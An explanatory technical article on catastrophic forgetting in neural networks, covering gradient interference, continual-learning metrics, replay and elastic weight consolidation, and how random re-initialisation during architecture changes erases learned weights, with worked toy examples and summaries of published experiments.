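# Catastrophic forgetting in continual learning, and how changing a network's architecture between tasks can cause it

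## Learning tasks in sequence, and how forgetting is measured

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. Its best-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which an artificial neural network's performance on earlier tasks often drops by a large amount, sometimes to nothing, after it learns later ones. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that updating a large network on new data alone does not work, so companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, at great expense.

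A network can lose an old skill in two ways. Usually, training on new data changes the weights that the skill depends on. But engineers sometimes enlarge the network or reset part of it between tasks, and if they fill the altered parts with random weights, the skill can be gone before new training starts. The field developed its vocabulary and measurements to deal with the first kind of loss, which has the longer history.

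### Weights, losses and tasks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds the products, and usually applies a simple fixed function to the sum before passing it on. The network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the way they connect. The weights store what the network has learned from data. The last layer, called the output layer, turns the activity of the earlier layers into a prediction.

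Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network's predictions are far from the correct answers. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases. A gradient step subtracts from each weight its entry multiplied by a small number η, called the learning rate. Training repeats this step many times, each time on a small batch of examples.

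In continual learning, a task is a dataset with its own loss, such as images of zeros and ones that the network must tell apart. The task boundary is the point when training moves from one task's data to the next. Ordinary training leaves the network unchanged at this boundary and only switches the data.

### The addition-facts experiment

Early researchers knew that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but they underestimated by how much. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested a network on simple arithmetic in 1989 and found otherwise. Their network had 28 input units, 50 units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and 24 output units. They trained it on the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1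 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 sums that involve a two.

The network forgot the ones almost at once. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that they fell to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forgot more gradually in a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. This contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the network's interference catastrophic.

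Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment and then retrained the network on the ones sums. It relearned them faster than it learned a new set of sums, so the weights still held useful information even though the network no longer gave the correct answers. French adds that later work found cases where more of the old learning was lost. A score of zero on an old task therefore does not show how much of the old learning remains in the network.

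### Why a step on one task harms another

Call the tasks A and B, their losses $L_A$ and $L_B$, and the gradients of those losses $g_A$ and $g_B$. A gradient step on task B moves the weights θ to θ − η$g_B$. Over so short a distance the loss of task A changes almost in a straight line, so its own gradient predicts the change:

$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

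The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) derive the formula and show that its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

If the dot product of the two tasks' gradients is negative, a small step on task B raises the loss of task A, which researchers call interference. If it is positive, the loss of A falls even though the network saw no data from A, which they call transfer. If it is zero, as when the two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the step leaves the loss of A essentially unchanged. The dot product is the same whichever task comes first, so to first order a step on A would hurt or help B just as a step on B hurts or helps A. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) build on this symmetry in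 *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. They observe that sharing weights between tasks creates the potential for both effects, so keeping every task's weights separate avoids interference but also gives up transfer.

A network with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, can show the harm. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for an input $(x_1, x_2)$, and let the loss be half the squared error. Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with correct output 2. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with correct output 0. Training on A from weights of (0, 0) raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), where A's loss is zero. Training on B then shrinks $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the output on B's example depends only on $w_1$.

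Suppose these steps have brought the weights to (0.5, 1). The output on A's example is then 1.5, which is 0.5 too low, so $g_A$ = (−0.5, −0.5). The output on B's example is 0.5, which is 0.5 too high, so $g_B$ = (0.5, 0). The dot product is −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.025 in A's loss from the next step on B, and the exact rise is 0.026. If the correct output for B were 1 instead of 0, $g_B$ would be (−0.5, 0), the dot product would be +0.25, and a step of the same size would lower A's loss by roughly as much. With the correct output at 0, training on B ends at (0, 1), where the output on A's example is 1 instead of 2.

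The formula misses the harm done by the first step on B, which comes from the curvature of the loss. At (1, 1) task A's gradient is exactly zero, so the predicted harm of that step is also zero. A well-trained network is generally in a similar position, near a low point of the old loss. Once the weights have moved off the low point, $g_A$ is no longer zero, and the remaining steps on B do harm of the kind the formula describes.

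### The same network can usually learn both tasks

The two-weight network can solve both tasks, since weights of (0, 2) give the correct output on both examples. Training that alternates between A and B converges to these weights. Training on B alone stops at (0, 1) because only A's example produces a gradient that raises $w_2$.

Larger networks behave the same way. Murre reports that McCloskey and Cohen's network had no trouble when its training examples came from the whole set of sums. In his own simulations of sequential learning, enlarging the hidden layer from 5 to 20 units made little difference to the interference and, if anything, made recall slightly worse. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, made 20 tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, by rotating the images through a different fixed angle for each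 task. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units classified 89% of test images correctly after five passes over all the tasks shuffled together. The same network classified only 43% correctly after training on the tasks in turn, with five passes over each. Lack of capacity cannot explain that gap, though a long enough sequence of tasks may still exceed the capacity of a network of fixed size.

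### Three settings

The difficulty of a task sequence depends a good deal on what the network receives at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings and illustrate them by splitting the ten MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each.

- In task-incremental learning the network receives the identity of the task along with the image, so it only has to choose between, say, zero and one.
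- In domain-incremental learning the question stays the same while the inputs change, and the network must say whether a digit is even or odd without knowing which task the image belongs to.
- In class-incremental learning the network must pick the right digit out of all ten, again without knowing the task.

The last setting is the hardest, largely because the network has to separate digits that it never saw together during training. In the task-incremental setting, an engineer could avoid forgetting by training a separate network for each task, so the more interesting question is whether one shared network can do better for the resources it uses. A reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the setting, because choosing between two known candidates is much easier than choosing among ten.

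### The score table

To follow performance over a sequence, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on every task each time it finishes training on one. Let $R(j,i)$ be its performance on task $i$ after training on task $j$. These values form a table with a row for each task the network has just trained on and a column for each task it is tested on. Here is an invented example with three tasks, using accuracy as the measure.

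| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The empty cells would hold scores on tasks the network has not yet trained on. Researchers use these scores to measure forward transfer, which is how much training on earlier tasks helps with later ones.

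Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. For $T$ tasks it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(T,i)$$

and in the example it comes to (0.60 + 0.72 + 0.93) / 3 = 0.75.

Forgetting compares the final score on each earlier task with the best score that the network ever had on it. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the average as

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j<T} R(j,i) - R(T,i)\right)$$

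Task 1 peaked at 0.94 and ended at 0.60, a drop of 0.34. Task 2 fell from 0.92 to 0.72, a drop of 0.20. Average forgetting is 0.27.

Backward transfer starts instead from the score that the network had immediately after training on the task in question:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R(T,i) - R(i,i)\right)$$

Task 1 contributes 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 and task 2 contributes 0.72 − 0.92 = −0.20, so backward transfer is −0.25. The two measures differ in size because training on task 2 improved task 1 from 0.90 to 0.94. The forgetting measure includes the later loss of that gain, while backward transfer leaves it out. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the maximum for this reason.

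The sign matters when comparing papers, because good retention means low forgetting but high backward transfer. Severe forgetting gives a large positive value for the first measure and a large negative value for the second. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) prints both formulas side by side. Singh and colleagues write the two indices in the opposite order, with the tested task first. They also include the final score when they take the maximum, so their forgetting is never negative, whereas under the definition above a negative value means that an old task has improved.

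None of these numbers is enough on its own. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and another that scores the reverse because it never learned the second task. Both have the same average accuracy. In a less extreme case from the rotated-digit experiment, the network trained in sequence with one pass over each task reached an average accuracy of 0.53, against 0.83 for shuffled data, but its backward transfer was only −0.08. These figures imply that it scored about 0.61 on each task just after training on it, so most of the shortfall came from learning the tasks poorly. With five passes, it scored about 0.81 on each new task, but backward transfer of −0.40 lowered its final average to 0.43, so that shortfall was mostly due to forgetting. To measure failures to learn directly, Chaudhry and colleagues use intransigence,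 which is the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus the sequential learner's accuracy on its newest task.

### A definition without task scores

All of these measures require someone to divide the data into tasks and test the model on each one. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on tasks. Suppose a model generates answers from its own predictions about data it might see, then trains on those answers. They contain nothing new to the model, so its predictions, averaged over many such simulated runs, should stay the same. If they change, the update has destroyed information. The paper defines the propensity to forget as the size of this change after a chosen number of simulated updates.

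They prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which keeps a full probability distribution over its possible parameter values and updates it by Bayes' rule, has zero propensity to forget. Its parameters still change with every observation, so a change in parameters need not mean a loss of information. Gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, does not meet the condition even when all the data come from a single unchanging source. In a small classification network, the propensity jumped at the task boundary, as expected.

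Sanati and colleagues object that accuracy-based scores mix the loss of old knowledge with the benefit of new learning, and that a model's behaviour can change a good deal before its accuracy does. That seems right, but their replacement measure also has limits. They acknowledge that a learner that ignores all new data also scores zero. In their experiments, networks trained most efficiently at an intermediate propensity to forget, so a low value does not show that a learner is good. Absolute values also do not carry over from one kind of problem to another. The measure is better used alongside accuracy-based scores than in place of them.

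### Two remedies for a network of fixed shape

Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training, which makes sequential training more like training on everything at once. In the two-weight network, training on task A's single example alongside B's leads to (0, 2) and to correct answers on both. In 1992 Murre tried an early form he named random rehearsal, in which the network trained on a few randomly drawn old patterns along with each new one. This greatly reduced interference, while rehearsing only the most recent patterns helped far less for the same total amount of rehearsal. Replay requires storage and repeated computation, although van de Ven and colleagues cite evidence that fairly small amounts can be enough, since keeping a skill usually takes less training than acquiring it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead use the stored examples to compute a gradient for each old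 task. If any of these has a negative dot product with the new task's gradient, they replace the new gradient with the nearest vector that has no negative dot product with any old task's gradient. On the rotated digits, with five passes over each task in sequence, this method reached 0.89, the same as shuffled training.

The other standard remedy stores no old examples and instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. While the network trains on task B, the method minimises

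$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_k^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_k^{*}$ is the value of weight $k$ at the end of task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_k$ comes from the Fisher information, which is large for a weight if small changes to it would alter the network's predictions on A's data considerably. To keep the computation manageable, the method treats every weight as independent of the others, and the two-weight network shows what that can cost. Both weights matter equally to task A, so give each an importance of 1 and set λ to 1. Training on B then ends at (0.5, 1), with an output of 1.5 on A's example and 0.5 on B's, half a unit wrong on each. The solution at (0, 2) still exists, but reaching it means raising $w_2$ to make up for the fall in $w_1$, and the penalty charges for both moves. Van de Ven and colleagues report that methods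 of this family have had success in task-incremental and domain-incremental learning and often struggle in the class-incremental setting. Like replay, they act only on the training that follows a task boundary, so they cannot prevent damage that engineers do at the boundary itself by replacing trained weights with random ones.

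## What random re-initialisation erases

An engineer who changes a network between tasks has to give every weight in the new network a value. Random re-initialisation replaces some or all of the trained weights with random values. The weights that keep their trained values form a set K, and the replaced weights form a set R. Each weight in R gets a new value from the distribution that supplied the starting values before training, often a normal distribution centred on zero with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. The new values don't depend on the old weights or on any data.

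The set R can contain the whole network, one layer or a few units. The weights of added units have no trained values, so they belong to R unless the engineer computes values for them in another way. A more general change of shape leaves no weight-by-weight match between the old and new networks. Hahn and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* that the new network must then start from random weights, unless some method transfers the old ones.

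Redrawing the weights in R does no harm if the old outputs do not depend on them. *NISPA* (Gurbuz and Dovrolis, 2022) describes a method that freezes the connections that matter for old tasks and redraws all the others at each task boundary. The method first removes every connection from an unfrozen unit into a frozen one, so the random values cannot reach the units that compute the old answers.

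The terms vary between papers. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) call random re-initialisation, as defined above, "re-randomisation". They use "re-initialisation" for restoring the exact values a layer had before training.

### The jump at the boundary and the change afterwards

Let $\theta_A$ be the weights at the end of task A, $\theta_0$ the weights right after the engineer's change and before any training on task B, and $\theta_B$ the weights at the end of task B. The total rise in the loss of task A splits into two terms:

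$$L_A(\theta_B) - L_A(\theta_A) = \underbrace{L_A(\theta_0) - L_A(\theta_A)}_{\text{boundary jump}} + \underbrace{L_A(\theta_B) - L_A(\theta_0)}_{\text{later change}}$$

The formula holds even if $\theta_0$ has more entries than $\theta_A$, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. Under ordinary training the jump is zero, so all the forgetting comes from the later change.

Forgetting during later training can be negative, meaning that accuracy on the old task recovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies 90% of task A's test images correctly, that a redraw cuts this to 20%, and that replay during task B brings it back to 85%. A table of scores at the end of each task would show only the 90% and the 85%, a loss of five points. A network that never changed shape and lost five points to ordinary interference would have the same entries, but the redrawn network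 could not do task A for part of task B's training and needed stored data to recover. One extra test, between the engineer's change and the first training step, is enough to measure the 70-point jump.

The split can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the jump reduces performance on task A to chance level, later training can lower it almost no further, so a training method that doesn't protect old tasks will look harmless.

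### A network that computes the absolute value

A small network illustrates what a redraw does. It has one input x, two hidden units, one output and no constant terms. Each hidden unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The input weights are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1. The hidden activities are (2, 0) for x = 2 and (0, 2) for x = −2. The output is their sum, so the network computes the absolute value of x. Task A is to output |x| for the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the network's mean squared error on it is zero.

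The same network also computes the absolute value exactly with input weights of 2 and −0.5 and output weights of 0.5 and 2. But combining the original input weights with these output weights would make it return 0.5x for positive inputs and 2|x| for negative ones, a mean squared error of 1.56, even though each layer came from a network that computes the absolute value exactly. The function it computes depends on how the weights of both layers fit together. Random re-initialisation draws each weight independently, so it keeps the architecture, which determines what the network could compute, but loses the combination of weights that made it compute this function.

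Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence of this in a larger network, with three hidden layers of 256 units, which they trained on the MNIST digits. They altered one layer at a time and tested the network without retraining it. Giving any single layer new random values reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. When they instead restored a layer's own starting values, the network tolerated the change in every layer except the first, which was very sensitive to it. The starting values also contained no information about digits, so the likely explanation is that the rest of the network had trained alongside them and still fitted them.

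Suppose the engineer widens the absolute-value network to three hidden units and redraws all the weights. The new input weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new output weights are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1. For a positive input, the output is (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1)x, which is 0.04x. For a negative input, all three weighted inputs are negative, so every hidden unit outputs zero.

| Input | Correct output | Hidden activities | Output | Squared error |
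|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4.00 |
| −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.08 | 3.69 |

The mean squared error rises from zero to 2.40, which is the boundary jump. Widening the network did not by itself cause this jump, because a third unit with an output weight of zero would have left every output unchanged.

Refitting the output weights repairs only the positive half of the task. Setting all three output weights to 1 gives exactly x for positive inputs. For negative inputs the output is zero whatever the output weights are, so the error cannot fall below (4 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. Adding a constant to the output would lower the error to 0.23, but the network would still give the same output for −2 and −1. Gradient descent also cannot learn directly from the negative examples, because a ReLU unit that outputs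 zero passes back no gradient. These examples would change no weight until training on positive examples had pushed some input weight below zero.

This draw was unlucky. If each input weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, three of them all share a sign one time in four, but ten do so only one time in 512. A wide random layer would therefore nearly always contain units of both signs, and refitting the output weights would restore the absolute value function exactly, even though no trained weight had survived. Random features can be good enough for an easy task like this one.

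Redrawing only the output weights of the original two-unit network, to 0.4 and −0.6, makes the output 0.4x for positive inputs and −0.6|x| for negative ones. The error is 3.65, larger than after redrawing everything. Yet two examples with opposite signs restore the network exactly. The input 1 activates only one hidden unit, so its correct answer fixes that unit's output weight at 1, and the input −1 does the same for the other unit. With two positive examples, the other output weight could take any value, and if it stayed at −0.6 the error would be 3.20.

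Redrawing only the input weights, to 0.5 and 0.3, does less visible damage. The output for positive inputs is 0.8x and the error is 1.30, but the best refit of the output weights lowers the error only to 1.25.

| Weights redrawn | Error right after the redraw | Error after the best refit of the output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at width three | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| Input weights only | 1.30 | 1.25 |
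| Output weights only | 3.65 | 0 |

The largest jump in the table is the only one that two examples can undo, so the size of a jump is a poor guide to how much the re-initialisation destroyed.

### Lost representations and misaligned output layers

The representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden layers. After the redraw of the output weights, the hidden layer still responds differently to each of the four inputs, but the output layer is misaligned with it. After the redraw of the input weights, −2 and −1 both produce no hidden activity, so the representation has lost the difference between them and no output layer can give them different outputs.

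Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe the difference geometrically. They treat each feature of the input as a vector in the space of hidden activities, and measure how cleanly the layer encodes feature $i$, with vector $\phi_i$, by its allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if its vector is perpendicular to every other feature's vector, and is defined as 0 if its vector has shrunk to nothing. In the absolute-value network, the positive part of x has the vector (1, 0) and the negative part has (0, 1), so both have capacity 1. In the redrawn three-unit network, the positive part has the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and still has capacity 1, while the negative part has (0, 0, 0) and capacity 0. Training can rotate or rescale these vectors. If features keep their full capacity,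 adjusting the weights that read them recovers the lost performance, but later layers cannot recover lost capacity.

Researchers usually tell the two conditions apart with a linear probe. They freeze the hidden layers, fit a new output layer to them using labelled examples of the old task, and measure its accuracy on test examples. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy from before a new task to after it. The paper gives the example of shuffling the units that feed the output layer. The network's own accuracy collapses because each output weight now multiplies the wrong unit, but a probe would score the same because the features are as useful as before.

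Let $R(j,i)$ be, as before, the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and let $P(j,i)$ be the accuracy of a probe fitted at the same moment. The total drop on task $i$ after the last task $T$ is then

$$R(i,i) - R(T,i) = \big[P(i,i) - P(T,i)\big] + \big[(P(T,i) - R(T,i)) - (P(i,i) - R(i,i))\big]$$

The first bracket is representation forgetting. The second measures misalignment, as the growth in the gap between the probe and the network's own output layer. This splits the damage by where it lies in the network rather than when it happens, so either kind can occur in the boundary jump or in the later change.

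A probe score is hard to interpret without a baseline because, as the wide random layer showed, features never trained on the old task can still support it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods for making networks forget chosen data on request, describes a reference network retrained as the standard for complete forgetting. That network scored 0% on the class to be forgotten, yet a linear probe on its features still scored 45%. A probe score of 45% on a forgotten class would therefore be no evidence that the network retained any memory of it. Useful baselines are an untrained network of the same shape and the same network just before it learned the task.

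The other common test measures how quickly the damaged network relearns the old task, compared with how quickly a fresh network learns it or how quickly the damaged network learns a new task of similar difficulty, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with the addition facts. Since this training can adjust every layer, the test can detect knowledge that a linear probe misses. It is less specific, because generally useful features speed up learning whether or not they came from the old task. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on half of the classes, then on the other half, then on the original half again, for 90 passes over the data each time. Accuracy on the original half recovered quickly. In one architecture it clearly ended above that of a network that had spent all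 270 passes on that half alone, so training on the other half had improved the features as well as disturbing them.

### How ordinary forgetting divides

The same tests, applied to a network whose shape never changes, show what sequential training does on its own, which gives a baseline for judging a redraw. Ramasesh and colleagues ran several of them on the two halves of CIFAR-10, using three standard image-classification architectures, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. They first froze blocks of early layers after task 1 and trained only the rest on task 2. Freezing the earliest layers hardly affected accuracy on task 2, so the features those layers had learned on task 1 also worked for task 2. They then compared each layer's responses to task 1 images before and after ordinary training on task 2. The early layers had changed little, while the layers nearest the output had changed a lot. In those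 late layers, the new responses to task 1 images were more similar to the responses to task 2 images than to the original responses to task 1 images.

In another test, they trained the whole network on task 2 and then reset groups of layers to their values from the end of task 1. Resetting the late layers recovered far more accuracy on task 1 than resetting the same number of early layers. Together, these tests suggest that forgetting happens mainly in the late layers.

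A linear model fitted to the network's internal activities after task 2 also measured how much information about task 1 remained. The same kind of model, fitted to the activities of an untrained network, served as a control. Random guessing among five classes would score 20%.

| Accuracy on task 1 (%) | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task 2 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After task 2 | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
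| Linear model on activities after task 2 | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Linear model on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The linear model recovered between 83% and 96% of the lost accuracy, and the control shows that this was not just because it had many activities to use. However, the model could use every layer of the network, whereas the usual probe uses only the last hidden layer. After task 2, it gave less weight to the late layers and more to the earlier ones. Much of the recovered information came from layers that had changed less, so the results are consistent with the changes in the late layers.

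Anthes, Thorat and colleagues used the more usual kind of probe in *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023). They trained a network with four convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across an image) on CIFAR-10, then on ten tasks in turn, each with ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar collection. Each task had its own output layer, and they ran the sequence five times with classes assigned to tasks at random. After every task they fitted new diagnostic output layers for all the tasks. They counted a fall in diagnostic accuracy as true forgetting, and the gap in accuracy between the diagnostic and original output layers as misalignment.

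Misalignment was the largest part of the loss, and a linear output layer could still read all but a small part of the old information. Anthes and colleagues tested whether the representation had moved as a rigid whole by rotating, shifting and uniformly rescaling each task's later activities to match those from just after the network learned that task. This recovered about half of the accuracy gap between the original and diagnostic output layers, so the rest of the misalignment came from changes of shape. Features from earlier tasks already supported tasks the network had not yet learned, but diagnostic accuracy on a task rose clearly when the network trained on it and stayed above its earlier level for many tasks afterwards. A wider last hidden layer reduced every kind of damage.

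In a follow-up paper, *Keep Moving*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) showed that a change of activity in the last hidden layer can harm an old task only along the directions that affect that task's output. If the output weights are 1 and 1, for example, a shift in the hidden activities from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.3) leaves the output at 1. Ordinary training can move the features a long way in such harmless directions, whereas randomly re-initialising the hidden layers replaces the activity in all directions at once.

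Davari and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a shorter but more varied sequence of tasks, from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to indoor scenes, bird species and flowers. Under plain training, accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily when measured at the network's own output layer and much less when measured with a probe. Methods designed to prevent forgetting also had a smaller advantage when measured with a probe. Elastic weight consolidation with a strong penalty retained the most, but it reached only 42% accuracy on the scenes when it learned them, compared with 57% for plain training.

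*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results. They trained a ResNet on one half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other, and accuracy on the first half fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. They then fitted a linear map from the network's new activities back to its old ones. With this map, a probe kept from before the second half regained most of its accuracy, but not all. Recovery was complete only for learning without forgetting, a distillation method that trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs. A nonlinear map did not recover significantly more. Over ten tasks from another image collection, the linear map recovered slightly less as more tasks followed, both with plain training and with some of the methods meant to reduce forgetting.

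Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) find in *Heads collapse, features stay* that how much of the loss lies in the representation depends on the setting and the network. In one experiment they split CIFAR-100 into four tasks, replayed 5% of the old data, and narrowed the last hidden layer to ten units. In class-incremental learning the network's own accuracy fell by 52 points and the probe's by 26, so about half of the loss lay in the representation. In task-incremental learning the falls were 18 and 15 points, so most of the loss lay in the representation. Anthes and colleagues found the opposite for task-incremental learning in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*. The ten-unit layer may well explain the difference, since a narrow layer has little room for features that the current task does not use.

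Lanzillotta and colleagues' main result is that replaying a small store of old examples was enough to keep the representation usable, while the output layer needed a far larger store. The gap between the two closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. They attribute this to long training, which pulls the features of the stored examples tightly around their class averages. Many different output layers then classify the stored examples perfectly but still misclassify other images from the same classes. The same problem occurs in the absolute-value network when its store holds only positive examples.

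All these recoveries use data from the old task. Fitting a probe requires labelled examples, and the map that Filus and colleagues fitted requires old images and the network's original responses to them. Without such data, a deployed network fails at the old task whether its representation is lost or its output layer is misaligned. The distinction matters for repair, which can take anything from a handful of examples to full retraining.

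### Which layers the redraw replaces

Re-initialising the whole network leaves only the features of an untrained network with the same architecture. Ramasesh and colleagues fitted a linear model to such features as a control. In all three architectures, it scored lower on the first task than the trained network's own output layer did after training on the second task. On these tasks, then, re-initialising the whole network and refitting on old data would do worse than ordinary forgetting with no refitting. Training on the second task would afterwards add features that partly suit the first, so re-initialisation could compare better by the end.

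When a single layer is re-initialised, the network's accuracy immediately afterwards often doesn't show what has survived. In the small network that Zhang and colleagues trained on digits, re-initialising either an early layer or a late one led to random guessing. But the experiments on ordinary forgetting suggest that the two destroy different things. Early layers hold general features that several tasks can share. If an engineer re-initialises one of them, training on task B may well build new features of the same general sort, but nothing in that training ensures that they are arranged as the trained later layers require.

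Re-initialising a late hidden layer instead leaves the general features below it intact, and the rest can be retrained on old data. In a similar experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues froze the network's early stages after task 2 and retrained the last few on task 1. Retraining only a couple of stages brought accuracy back to nearly its original level. However, those stages started from their values at the end of task 1, so a random start would probably need more data or more training steps.

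Some architectures tolerate a redraw much better. A residual network, such as ResNet, consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input and pass on the sum, so the input still gets through if a block's weights become random. Zhang and colleagues tested a residual network with four stages of four blocks, which classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With random weights in one block of every stage, it still classified 88.2% correctly. On the harder ImageNet task, however, many blocks in the smaller residual networks were sensitive to a reset. Layers that survived being reset one at a time also generally failed when all of them were reset together, although a carefully chosen set could include about half of the layers, so testing one layer cannot show that it is safe to redraw several.

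In those residual networks, performance held up when the output layer was reset to its own initial values, but not when it was given new random ones. Redrawing these weights at the task boundary only misaligns the output layer with the hidden layers, which keep their trained weights and their responses to old inputs. The output layer can be refitted if labelled examples of the old task are still available, but training on a new task through a random output layer can then damage the hidden layers.

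## An experiment that separates changing the architecture from discarding the weights

When an engineer widens a network at a task boundary and redraws its weights, the network gets a new architecture and loses its trained weights. If it then does badly on an old task, the score alone cannot show which change caused this. Hahn and Raghavan ran an experiment that can help separate the two. They trained networks in two ways, using the same search procedure to choose new architectures in both. In one, they gave the new network random weights, and in the other, they computed its starting weights from the old ones.

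They were mainly interested in the second version. They use theorems to argue that a network cannot handle a long series of dissimilar tasks by adjusting its weights alone, so its architecture has to change too. The usual way to recover from such a change is to retrain the new network on all the available data, which they think takes too much computation. They included the random version as a comparison, but it is the part of the experiment most relevant to forgetting.

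### How the search chooses a wider network

The search adjusts the number of units in each hidden layer and, in image networks, the size of the filters. One example is a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and 10 outputs, written [784, 50, 50, 10]. The search tests three slightly wider neighbours: [784, 60, 50, 10], [784, 50, 60, 10] and [784, 60, 60, 10]. It trains each one from random weights on a random sample of data from the current and earlier tasks, then compares its loss with that of the current architecture. If any neighbour has a lower loss, the search moves to the best one and tests that network's neighbours. It stops when the loss drops a chosen percentage below that of the original architecture, or after five rounds. With steps of ten units, the largest network it can reach is [784, 100, 100, 10].

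Because the candidates start from random weights, the search finds the shape that learns best from scratch in a short run. That suits the re-initialised version of the experiment, but a different shape might make the best use of the old weights, and the search has no way to find it.

The paper's appendix describes a somewhat different search. It moves in steps of 16 units, can shrink a layer as well as widen it, and runs only if the loss has risen by more than a tenth since the previous task. At some task boundaries, then, the architecture would stay the same and the weights would not be redrawn.

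### How the transfer works

The weights between two layers form a matrix W, with a row for each unit that receives signals and a column for each unit that sends them. If the layers get wider, W no longer fits. Hahn and Raghavan multiply it by a matrix on each side to produce a matrix V of the right size:

$$V = A\,W\,B^{T}$$

A has a row for each new receiving unit and a column for each old one. B does the same for the sending units, and the superscript T means that its rows and columns swap places. Every entry of V is then a weighted sum of the entries of W. These are the sizes when [64, 128, 128, 10] grows to [64, 256, 256, 10]:

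| Connections | Old weights W | A | B | New weights V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 128 × 64 | 256 × 128 | 64 × 64 | 256 × 64 |
| First to second hidden layer | 128 × 128 | 256 × 128 | 256 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 10 × 128 | 10 × 10 | 256 × 128 | 10 × 256 |

The transfer has four steps:

1. Give A and B starting values for every layer.
2. Freeze W and train only A and B, with the network using V as its weights.
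3. Keep the resulting V as the weights of the new network, and discard A, B and W.
4. Train every entry of V in the ordinary way.

For image networks, the same formula enlarges a 3 × 3 filter to 5 × 5, where A and B are both 5 × 3.

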